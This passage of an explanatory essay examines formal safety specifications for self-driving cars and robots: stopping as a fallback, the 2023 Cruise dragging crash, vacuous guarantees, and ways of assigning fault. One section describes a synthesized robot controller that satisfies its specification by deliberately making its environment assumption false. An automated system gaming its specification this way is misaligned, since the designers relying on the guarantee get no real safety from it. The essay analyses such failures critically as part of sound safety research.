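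The formula requires an even larger gap in fast traffic. In the earlier example of a car that pulled in front of a faster one and braked to a halt, the gap would have to be 209 metres instead of 50. Most of that distance is unnecessary, because the formula allows for the two vehicles approaching head-on and assumes that the driver behind reacts only after the front car has stopped. If that driver reacted as soon as the front car braked, 66 metres would be enough.

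### Why planners settle for the weaker definition

Several planning papers mention the stronger standard but don't adopt it. In the REFINE paper, Liu and colleagues write that a planner could require the car to leave surrounding vehicles enough time to stop, and that their method could accommodate this, but they use the ordinary definition "in the interest of simplicity". *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (Michaux, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends REFINE with a faster way to calculate distances in dense traffic. It acknowledges that stopping may sometimes be unsafe and suggests another remedy, requiring the car to end up in an invariant set, a set of states it can remain in safely. It also keeps the ordinary definition for simplicity.

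The ordinary definition is simpler because the planner's task ends when the car stops. In the algorithm that Michaux and colleagues describe, the planner shuts down after the fallback braking manoeuvre, and the theorem still holds if the car then stays stopped in a traffic lane indefinitely. Under the passive-friendly definition, the planner would also have to work out what everyone nearby could do after the car stopped, using a reaction time and braking rate for each.

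This is a reasonable choice for a paper about computing reachable sets, but it makes the results look better than they would under the stronger standard. In the highway simulations described earlier, REFINE stopped without crashing in 39% of trials. Nobody has reported how many of those stops left enough room for the traffic behind.

### Where standing still does harm

People do run into stationary vehicles. The NTSB investigated crashes in which Fords using partial automation, which still requires an attentive driver, hit stopped vehicles. In one of these crashes, in Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and its driver was impaired and probably distracted by a phone. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 74 metres from 72 mph. A machine that allowed only for drivers who kept to the limit would have left this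 driver far too little room to stop, even if the driver had been paying attention.

Braking because something is approaching from behind can also cause a crash. In August 2024, Cruise recalled software that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to the recall record *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). Ordinary passive safety would sometimes require this behaviour, but the regulator's record lists it as a defect.

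A car stopped on a level crossing can be in danger even when an approaching train has enough distance to brake. A train travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 450 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the driver reacts. A car standing on the rails has passive safety, and it might also meet the passive-friendly condition if the train is far enough away when the car stops. But the train driver may not see the car around a bend. A sensible rule would forbid stopping on the rails at all.

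Some stops cause harm without a collision. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes numerous incidents in San Francisco in which Cruise's cars interfered with emergency responders or blocked streets. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance has not hit anyone, so it breaches none of the specifications compared so far, not even full safety.

A robot arm operating under power and force limiting may touch a person while it is moving. If it presses a hand against a table and then stops, its brakes may hold the hand there. The person needs the arm to back away or give way when pushed. But if somebody is trapped under a car, moving the car may injure them further, so neither freezing nor moving away after contact is right as a general rule for both machines.

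### Machines without a safe standstill

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because it needs forward speed to stay up. The earlier proofs of aircraft collision avoidance that Mitsch and colleagues cite therefore assume a constant forward speed throughout the manoeuvre. The closest the aircraft can come to stopping is to circle. At 20 metres per second and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 71 metres, so the aircraft needs a clear area more than 140 metres across for as long as it circles. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. Many machines on the ground make an emergency stop by cutting their power, but this would make the drone fall.

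Legged robots have a similar problem. Many of them have to keep moving their joints to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power makes them fall over. A heavy robot's fall is dangerous, and some humanoid robots weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h).

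A designer could still give such a robot a form of passive safety by counting it as stopped only when it is lying or sitting on the floor. The robot would then have to keep people out of the area it could fall into, and allow for anyone who might walk into that area during the fall. If the fall took one second and people walked at 1.6 metres per second, the 1.7-metre robot would need 3.3 metres of free space on every side. That would defeat the purpose of a robot meant to work right beside people. Neura Robotics told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid first tries to regain its balance after a fault, and collapses onto itself if it can't. This should reduce the area at risk, but it depends on enough joints still working.

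IEEE (2025) found that most existing robot safety standards still assume machines that are fixed in place or stable without active control. According to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI, ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, its industrial robot standard does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and its service robot standard does not apply to factories.

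ISO is developing a standard to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs, wheels or both. The project was approved in May 2025, and publication is planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part by February 2026, and the responsible committee was reviewing a draft by June 2026. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the work has to address new hazards such as falls after a loss of power.

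The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not settle what a humanoid should do in a home or a shop. A second part will deal with how companies install and use the robots. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a different international standard, which tests how well walking robots cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles rather than how safe they are.

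### The Cruise crash

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then did further harm by moving again. The fullest accounts come from two firms that Cruise hired. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of the engineering analysis blacked out.

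The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h), threw her into the robotaxi's lane and drove off. The robotaxi was travelling at 19.1 mph and began to brake a quarter of a second before it hit her. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact.

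The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Then it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision. After a frontal collision the car would have made an emergency stop, but after a side collision it was programmed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The car stopped again only because the resistance of her body made one wheel turn differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

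### Two harms with different causes

The San Francisco police considered the Nissan driver most at fault for the crash and cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds and 6.55 metres before the impact. With a reaction time of half a second, it would have needed to brake at about 14 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can manage.

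Koopman thinks the robotaxi should have driven more cautiously before that. It more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce their speed. The robotaxi had also tracked both her and the Nissan, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. With more caution, it might have been going slowly enough to stop, so Cruise's word "unavoidably" is too strong.

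The dragging is a much clearer case. Nobody else did anything between the robotaxi's first stop and when it moved again. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The Nissan driver started the sequence and may share liability for all of it, but Cruise's software was a separate cause of the dragging. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

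Cruise estimated in the recall report that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the fault would have caused 3 to 27 such collisions over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026.

The specifications judge the two harms as follows.

| Specification | First impact | Dragging |
|---|---|---|
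| Full safety | Breach | Breach |
| Passive safety and not-at-fault planning | Breach, because the car was moving | Breach, because the car was moving |
| Legal safety | No breach, because others had broken the traffic rules | Breach only if the assessment starts afresh after the car stops |
| RSS | Not responsible if the car responded properly and could not avoid her | Responsible, because a stopped car may not set off while the danger lasts |

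Passive safety correctly rules out the dragging, but it doesn't distinguish a collision that most drivers would have had from one that almost any driver would have prevented. RSS distinguishes them best. Legal safety is ambiguous because it gives no guarantee once others have broken the rules, as both the pedestrian and the Nissan driver had. A designer could restart the assessment when the car stops and treat the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle. But the proofs described earlier assume a starting state without a collision, and this car was already on top of her when it stopped.

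The case partly supports stopping, since the car would have avoided the second harm by staying where it was. But Cruise had programmed it to pull over because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Engineers call the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman points out that the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the least risky option. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design.

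Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for a remote operator and not move until it knows where everyone is, including anyone underneath it. When a Cruise car hit a pedestrian, remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her. Waiting a few more seconds would have delayed traffic very little.

### Writing safe stopping places into the specification

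Defenders of fallback manoeuvres can reply that a better specification would solve most of these problems. Pek's invariably safe sets already exclude places where lawful traffic could hit the stopped car, such as the middle of an intersection. Designers could also exclude level crossings and the exits of fire stations. Cruise's software chose how to stop based on the severity of a technical fault. With a moderate fault, the car would pull over to a safe place at the side of the road. With a more serious one, it would slow to a stop while avoiding high-risk areas such as intersections. If it lost its main driving system completely, it would stop in its lane.

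The first drawback of a stricter list of stopping places is that the fallback takes longer. A car travelling at 25 metres per second can brake to a halt in under four seconds. If it may stop only in a lay-by 500 metres ahead, it needs at least 20 seconds to get there and must prove that nobody can get in its way during that time. In most traffic, the regions that other road users could occupy grow too large for such a proof. The car would then have no valid fallback and could not use that stretch of road under the guarantee.

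A rule about permitted stopping places also depends on the car correctly identifying where it is. Cruise's car moved partly because a map error kept it from detecting that it was already in the right lane. Such errors matter more when the list of permitted places is stricter, and a collision may also have damaged the car's sensors.

Even if the map is correct, other road users can still make a stopping place unsafe. Pek's method allows a car to stop in its own lane because the law requires the drivers behind to keep a safe distance. A driver like the one in Philadelphia could still hit it. Ruling out stops in the lane would give more protection, but might leave the car nowhere to stop on a road without a hard shoulder.

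Rules about stopping can also conflict. If a car hits somebody on a level crossing, one rule forbids it to move because a person may be underneath, and another forbids it to stay on the rails. Even with a longer list of places where the car must not stop, its designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and the answer may depend on whether a train is coming.

### What would show that a standstill is safe enough

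Standing still can reasonably count as safe in a given place if staying there until help arrives is likely to do less harm than any movement the machine could still make. Judging this for cars requires crash rates per hour of standing still, separately for traffic lanes, hard shoulders, intersections and parking spaces. The available figures show how many cars were stationary when they crashed, but not how long they normally stand. Waymo's cars were stationary in 44% of the crashes in the insurance researchers' study. If they spend about 44% of their time stationary, they crash about as often per hour standing as moving, but if they spend only 10% of it stationary, their hourly crash rate is far higher when standing.

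Operators would also have to report what happens when their cars pull over, including near misses and cases where a remote operator intervened. Researchers could then reconstruct real collisions and use simulation to compare staying put, pulling over at once, and waiting for a remote operator before moving. Fire and ambulance services could supply records of how long stationary robotaxis delayed them, which no crash database contains.

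Manufacturers of legged robots could cut the power in many postures, with and without a load, and measure how far the robot falls and how hard it hits a dummy. They should repeat the tests with a failed joint, because a controlled collapse that needs every motor would not help in many of the emergencies it is meant for.

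## What remains of the guarantee once someone breaks the rules

Legal safety guarantees that if other people keep to the assumptions, no collision occurs. In ordinary logic, a statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Once somebody breaks an assumption, A is false, so the guarantee is true no matter what the car does next, which logicians call vacuous truth.

The two cars used earlier to explain the RSS safe distance show what this permits. When the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 6, the follower, 34.8 metres behind at 20 metres per second, has almost 60 metres to stop. After a response time of half a second, it could do so by braking at just over 4 metres per second squared. But if its only specification is "if the leader never brakes harder than 6, there is no collision", it could also carry on at 20 metres per second, drive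 into the stationary leader and still meet that specification.

The effect can outlast the violation. If the statement covers a whole day of driving and one driver brakes too hard in the morning, the statement stays true for the rest of the day whatever the car does, even if it hits law-abiding drivers.

Real designs add to the guarantee that holds only if others follow the rules. The Munich layer drops assumptions once they are broken, and RSS includes a fifth rule, but neither addition comes with a proof that the crash will not happen.

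Rules about duties have a similar problem. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider a designer who writes "the car ought to do this" as "the car necessarily does this". If the car then fails to do it, the rule contradicts the facts, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The rule therefore cannot express what the car ought to do after a breach, such as staying put after hitting somebody. The designer can express this in a logic made for obligations.

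### Controllers that make the assumption fail

Vacuous truth causes the most trouble when a program designs the controller. In reactive synthesis, a program takes assumptions about the surroundings and a set of guarantees, and constructs a controller that meets the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold. The program treats this as a game against the surroundings, which the controller can win by making an assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures a player so that losing would not break the promise.

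Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show a standard synthesis tool producing a robot controller that meets its specification by making its own assumption false. Two robots share a maze of six cells, in two rows of three, and can change rows only in the middle column. Each has to keep returning to two corners, one in each row. The tool designs a controller for the first robot, assuming that the second keeps visiting its own corners and so never blocks the middle for good. Under this controller, the first robot waits for the second to move to the upper row, then drives into the second robot's lower corner and stays there forever. The second robot can no longer visit both its corners, so the assumption is false and the controller meets its specification even though the first robot doesn't keep visiting its own corners.

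Majumdar and colleagues add the requirement that, at every point, the second robot must still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. Their algorithm then produces the sensible strategy, in which the robots take turns in the middle column. The running time still grows at the same rate with the size of the problem. However, a recording of a single run is not enough to check the requirement, because it also concerns what the second robot could have done.

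Their method protects assumptions about what others will eventually do, but a car can also break an assumption about distances. Suppose a specification assumes that every driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. A car that pulls in 10 metres in front of a faster one immediately makes this assumption false, and can then brake to a halt without breaching its specification. To prevent this, the designer has to limit the assumption to drivers who had a safe distance or have had time to restore it. RSS instead prevents it by making the car that cuts in responsible.

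### Tolerating some violations

Bloem and colleagues set four goals for a controller. It should be correct when the assumptions hold, do as well as possible when they do not, keep trying when it cannot guarantee success, and help others to fulfil the assumptions. Standard synthesis achieves only the first. In their example, an air traffic system can handle 100 planes at once. If a 101st arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still be formally correct.

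One remedy, which Ehlers and Topcu developed, is to tolerate a limited number of violations. As Bloem and colleagues describe it, a *k*-resilient system must keep its guarantees as long as at most *k* violations occur between periods without violations, and those periods are long enough for the system to recover.

The follower in the two-car example needs extra distance to tolerate a violation. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 for half a second, its stopping distance is 3 metres shorter. A follower that keeps 37.8 metres instead of 34.8 can therefore tolerate one such burst, and can tolerate another once it has dropped back to 37.8 metres. To tolerate a complete stop at 8 m/s², it needs 43.2 metres, the same distance RSS would require if the designer had assumed 8 from the start. Resilience therefore saves distance over that stricter assumption only if violations are brief and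 rare.

Automated analysis can also show how many violations a design already tolerates. In an example from *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014), a delivery robot must reach a target area without hitting an obstacle, on the assumption that it always moves as commanded. The analysis showed that the specification could tolerate five violations of this assumption, more than expected. Adding another guarantee reduced the number to one, because the target area is one cell away from the obstacle.

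A robot can also revise the assumptions while it runs. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) describes a method that repairs the specification after a violation but never changes assumptions marked as "hard". Like the Munich layer, the method works only if a new safe plan exists after the change.

### Limiting the damage in proportion

Another remedy is to require that a small violation cause only a small failure. *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that builds systems in which finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many failures. This guarantee is useful for a computer chip that can ignore one bad request and carry on, but it is far too weak for a car because it would allow any finite number of crashes.

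A useful version for cars would limit the severity of a crash. The two-car example has such a limit. Suppose the follower keeps 34.8 metres and makes only the minimum RSS response. If the leader brakes at *B*′ instead of 6, the square of the impact speed is

*v*² = 1600 × (1/6 − 1/*B*′)

which is never more than 44.4 times the excess, *B*′ − 6. The energy of the impact is therefore at most proportional to the violation. But speed grows with the square root of energy, so even a small violation does noticeable harm. An excess of 0.5 metres per second squared leads to an impact at 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h), more than half the impact speed for an excess of 2.

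A controller designed only to meet a worst-case bound like this may do no better even when it could. Bloem and colleagues therefore also discuss strategies for situations where nothing is certain to work. A car should never choose an action if another would do at least as well whatever other people do, and better in some cases. If a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, braking cannot guarantee that they will be unhurt, but they might jump back in time. If the road is otherwise empty, braking is clearly better than not braking. If a lorry is close behind, neither choice is better in every case, and the designer has to weigh harm to the pedestrian against harm from a rear collision.

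### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, designed "rulebooks" on the principle that a car must choose the least bad option even if every option breaks a rule (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks that rule. For a speed limit, the score can be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit, rather than only whether the car exceeded it. For collisions with people, they suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

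The rulebook also ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The ranking can be partial, which leaves some choices to the manufacturer. Censi and colleagues reported that their cars used about 15 rules and estimated that about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", would be needed to cover all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore.

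One experiment shows how the ranking changes the car's behaviour. In the planner's model of the scene, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it cannot avoid a collision. When the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse than others, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed than if it had swerved.

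The second rulebook makes the car accept a harder impact to avoid blame. Under a strict ranking, it is also true that no amount of harm under a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one. If "no collision at fault" ranks above "no collision caused by others", a scratch that is the car's fault counts as worse than a fatal crash that is not. A designer can avoid this by ranking harm to people above fault, and Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of their sample hierarchy. They want public regulation, not engineers, to settle the rankings that concern safety and liability.

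The table applies each remedy to the leader that brakes at 8 instead of 6.

| Specification | What the follower must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare conditional | Nothing | Allows a crash at full speed |
| No interference with the assumptions | Nothing, since it did not make the leader brake | Only prevents provoked violations |
| Tolerance of *k* violations | Avoid the crash, if there are no more than *k* | Needs a longer gap at all times |
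| Damage in proportion | Limit the energy of the impact | Allows some avoidable crashes |
| Rulebook with harm at the top | Brake hard enough to avoid the crash | No limit on harm proved in advance |

These remedies can be combined. A car could keep extra distance to allow for common violations, have a proven limit on the damage from larger ones, and use a rulebook to choose among the remaining actions.

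### Whether a program can work out who was at fault

A rulebook that ranks collisions by fault needs a way to compute fault, and so does any specification that excludes crashes others cause. RSS computes fault using rules about the proper response. Roohi and colleagues note that if a policy required nothing, no one would ever be at fault, but the policy would not prevent any accidents. A sound set of rules must therefore ensure that no one who obeys it is at fault and that at least one party is at fault in every crash.

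Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines responsibility by causes instead of rules. An action is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it, possibly after changing some other facts. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that have to change before the action makes the difference. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters could have reversed the result alone and has responsibility 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five others would first have to switch, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

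The two approaches can disagree about a crash that both drivers contributed to. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a crash in which one car turns onto a road in front of another, which keeps accelerating until they collide.

Under RSS, the turning car is responsible if it took right of way that the other car had not given. The car on the main road shares the responsibility if it had room to stop. Under the causal definition, if each driver alone could have prevented the crash, both have a responsibility of 1. These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them to divide the damages. Cosner and colleagues compare each car's movements with a standard learned from human driving. They conclude that the turning car was irresponsible to merge but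 that the accelerating car was "ultimately culpable". They acknowledge that this is only one possible interpretation.

On its own, the causal definition can assign less responsibility for worse driving. Suppose two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, approach each other in the middle of adjacent lanes 3 metres wide, so that they would pass with 1.2 metres to spare. If each drifts 0.7 metres towards the other, they collide, and each driver has a responsibility of 1, because either could have prevented the collision by staying in lane. If each drifts 1.3 metres, either mistake would have been enough to cause the collision, and each driver's responsibility falls to 1/2.

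A driver hit head-on by a wrong-way driver also has a responsibility of 1 if the model includes the decision to make the trip, because the crash would not have happened without the trip. Under RSS, the driver would not be to blame for being on the road. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a later definition that takes into account what is normal. This can bring traffic rules back into the calculation, but it requires someone to decide what counts as normal.

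Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect from an action, given what it knows beforehand. Suppose the driver on the main road thinks there is a 5% chance that the other car will pull out, and accelerating would be decisive if it did. The driver's blame for accelerating is then 0.05. If an attentive driver would have seen the other car's wheels turning and put the chance at 80%, the driver's blame by that standard is 0.8.

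They leave open which state of knowledge to use, and note that legal theories have used both what a person knew and what they should have known. For automated cars, the first standard might let an investigator read the car's actual estimate from its records, but a manufacturer could reduce its blame by installing software that is bad at predicting danger. The second standard avoids this problem but requires a model of what a competent driver would have expected.

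No efficient method is known for computing the causal degree in large models, but a crash between two cars may involve so few relevant facts that a program could try every combination. In such cases, a program can compute fault once people have chosen the facts, the rules and the standard of knowledge.

### Dividing the effort of avoiding a collision

Another approach is to decide in advance how much each party must do to avoid a collision, rather than to assign blame afterwards. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) describes optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), in which two robots each compute the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. Each makes at least half of that change and relies on the other to do the same.

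According to *NH-TTC* (2019), if two robots each try to avoid a collision entirely on their own, they move jerkily, because each dodges, sees that the way is clear and turns back towards its goal, which creates a new collision course. In the paper's method, a robot instead moves halfway to its best collision-free control at each step. If the other robot does nothing, the first makes half of the remaining change at the next step, so after five steps it has made about 97% of the full change. It can therefore make up for an uncooperative partner if it has enough time.

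When time is short, a duty to avoid a crash can itself cause one. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (Johnson, 2019) describes the car version of two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. Pedestrians can stop, but cars have too much momentum and may collide. Any rule that requires every car to evade regardless of what the others do, including the fifth rule of RSS, has this problem unless the cars choose compatible manoeuvres.

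The shares of responsibility for avoiding a collision don't have to be equal. *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences* (2022) sets each robot's share by how altruistic it is, such as 0.2 and 0.8 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. On the road, people expect the driver behind to do more to avoid a collision than the driver in front. Cosner and colleagues learned such expectations from recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district.

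The method uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that must stay above zero and may fall only slowly as it approaches zero. Suppose two cars are 10 metres apart and the rule lets the gap shrink by half its length per second, or 5 metres per second at this distance. If the cars share this limit evenly, each may approach at 2.5 metres per second. If the rear car has more responsibility, its limit might be 1.5 and the front car's 3.5. For any split, the individual limits add up to the total allowed, so the gap never shrinks too fast as long as both cars comply. If the front car instead approaches at 6 metres per second, the gap can shrink at up to 7.5, which exceeds the limit of 5, and the guarantee no longer holds.

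Cosner and colleagues tested three versions in 120 simulated ten-second scenes. They made the underlying driving program accelerate too much so that the safety rule had something to correct.

| Rule | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for the worst from others | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Equal shares | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Learned shares | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

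The learned shares appear to combine the safety of the first rule with the progress of the second. But if these are percentages of scenes, 0.83% is one scene out of 120 and 2.50% is three, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The tests also involved only vehicles, although a fair division of effort matters most with pedestrians.

Learning from people is also limited because it can show how much drivers yield, but not how much they should. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired behaviour in order to keep others safe. If drivers in a city habitually force cyclists to brake, a car trained on their behaviour would learn that cyclists bear most of the responsibility.

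### What a learning agent has no reason to learn

Many driving programs learn from rewards for progress and penalties for mistakes. If designers leave out the penalty for collisions that others cause, the program has little reason to avoid them. Suppose that a program loses 0.02 points in time by slowing down beside parked cars, and that if it doesn't slow down, it hits somebody who steps out unlawfully once in every 1,000 passes. With a penalty of 100 points per collision, it would lose 0.1 points on average by not slowing down, so it scores higher by slowing down only if the penalty is included.

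The agent may still learn some caution. Training runs often end after a collision, so an agent that crashes also loses the rewards it would have earned afterwards. If these are worth 10 points, the expected loss is 0.01 points, still too little in this example. Habits learned from penalised collisions may also carry over, since a car that brakes for a lawful pedestrian will probably brake for one who looks the same but is breaking the rules.

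No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this argument by removing the penalty only for collisions that others cause. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) comes closest, but it removed the penalty for all collisions. Without it, ChatScene-PPO, one of the programs compared, had a collision rate of 0.81. The program that the paper introduces, which also receives rewards based on its understanding of the scene, had the lowest rate of extreme collisions. Other rewards can therefore replace some of the effect of a collision penalty, but the experiment does not show what happens when the penalty depends on fault.

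Researchers treat fault in different ways. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) penalises agents for any collision with another vehicle, and the penalty grows with their speed. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead penalises a collision if the car could have avoided it by slowing down or changing lanes, a condition close to the fifth rule of RSS.

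Fault does appear in the scoring of finished programs. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, counts only at-fault collisions. A stationary car hit by another vehicle is never at fault, and a car hit from behind is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Any contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user counts as the car's fault, so a program cannot improve its score by ignoring people who cross unlawfully, though it could by ignoring some of the mistakes of other drivers.

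Safety checks during training do not necessarily teach an agent to guard against other people's rule-breaking. Krasowski and colleagues found that agents learned better if they received a penalty whenever the safety check corrected them. But a check based on legal safety allows a plan that is dangerous only if somebody else breaks a rule, so the agent would receive no penalty for it.

A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect. Researchers could train three versions of the same program, one penalized for every collision, one only for avoidable collisions, and one only for at-fault collisions, and then test them among simulated people who sometimes break the rules. They should also check whether the third version provokes violations, for example by cutting in and leaving the other driver too little room.

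### What would show that a wider duty is feasible

Engineers can already prove that a system meets some duties that apply after a violation. One such duty is the limit on impact energy in the two-car example, and the cut-in rule in UN Regulation 157 is exact enough to provide another. Whether a wider duty is feasible depends more on what would have to be given up to meet it and on how many people might break the rules at once.

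How much the duty slows the car depends on how close people are when they make their mistakes. The car in the earlier example, which had to be able to stop for a child 3 metres ahead, could drive at no more than about 18 km/h. If the duty only requires it to keep any impact below 20 km/h, the limit rises to about 24 km/h, which is still very slow. If the person is 10 metres ahead, the car could drive at 38 km/h and avoid hitting them at all, and at 15 metres it could drive at 48 km/h. Recordings from ordinary streets could show how often people step out at each distance. A proved duty could prevent many collisions with little delay if most people step out at 10 metres or more, but it would prevent few at normal speeds if most step out at 3 metres.

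No duty of this kind can cover every combination of mistakes. The boxed-in car from the beginning cannot escape if the drivers on both sides swerve at once, so researchers would have to assume a limit on simultaneous violations in any proof. They could use crash and near-miss records to estimate how often more than one person breaks a rule within the same few seconds. They would also have to prove that two cars with the same duty do not swerve into each other. Finally, they would have to test the result among human drivers, for whom no such proof exists.
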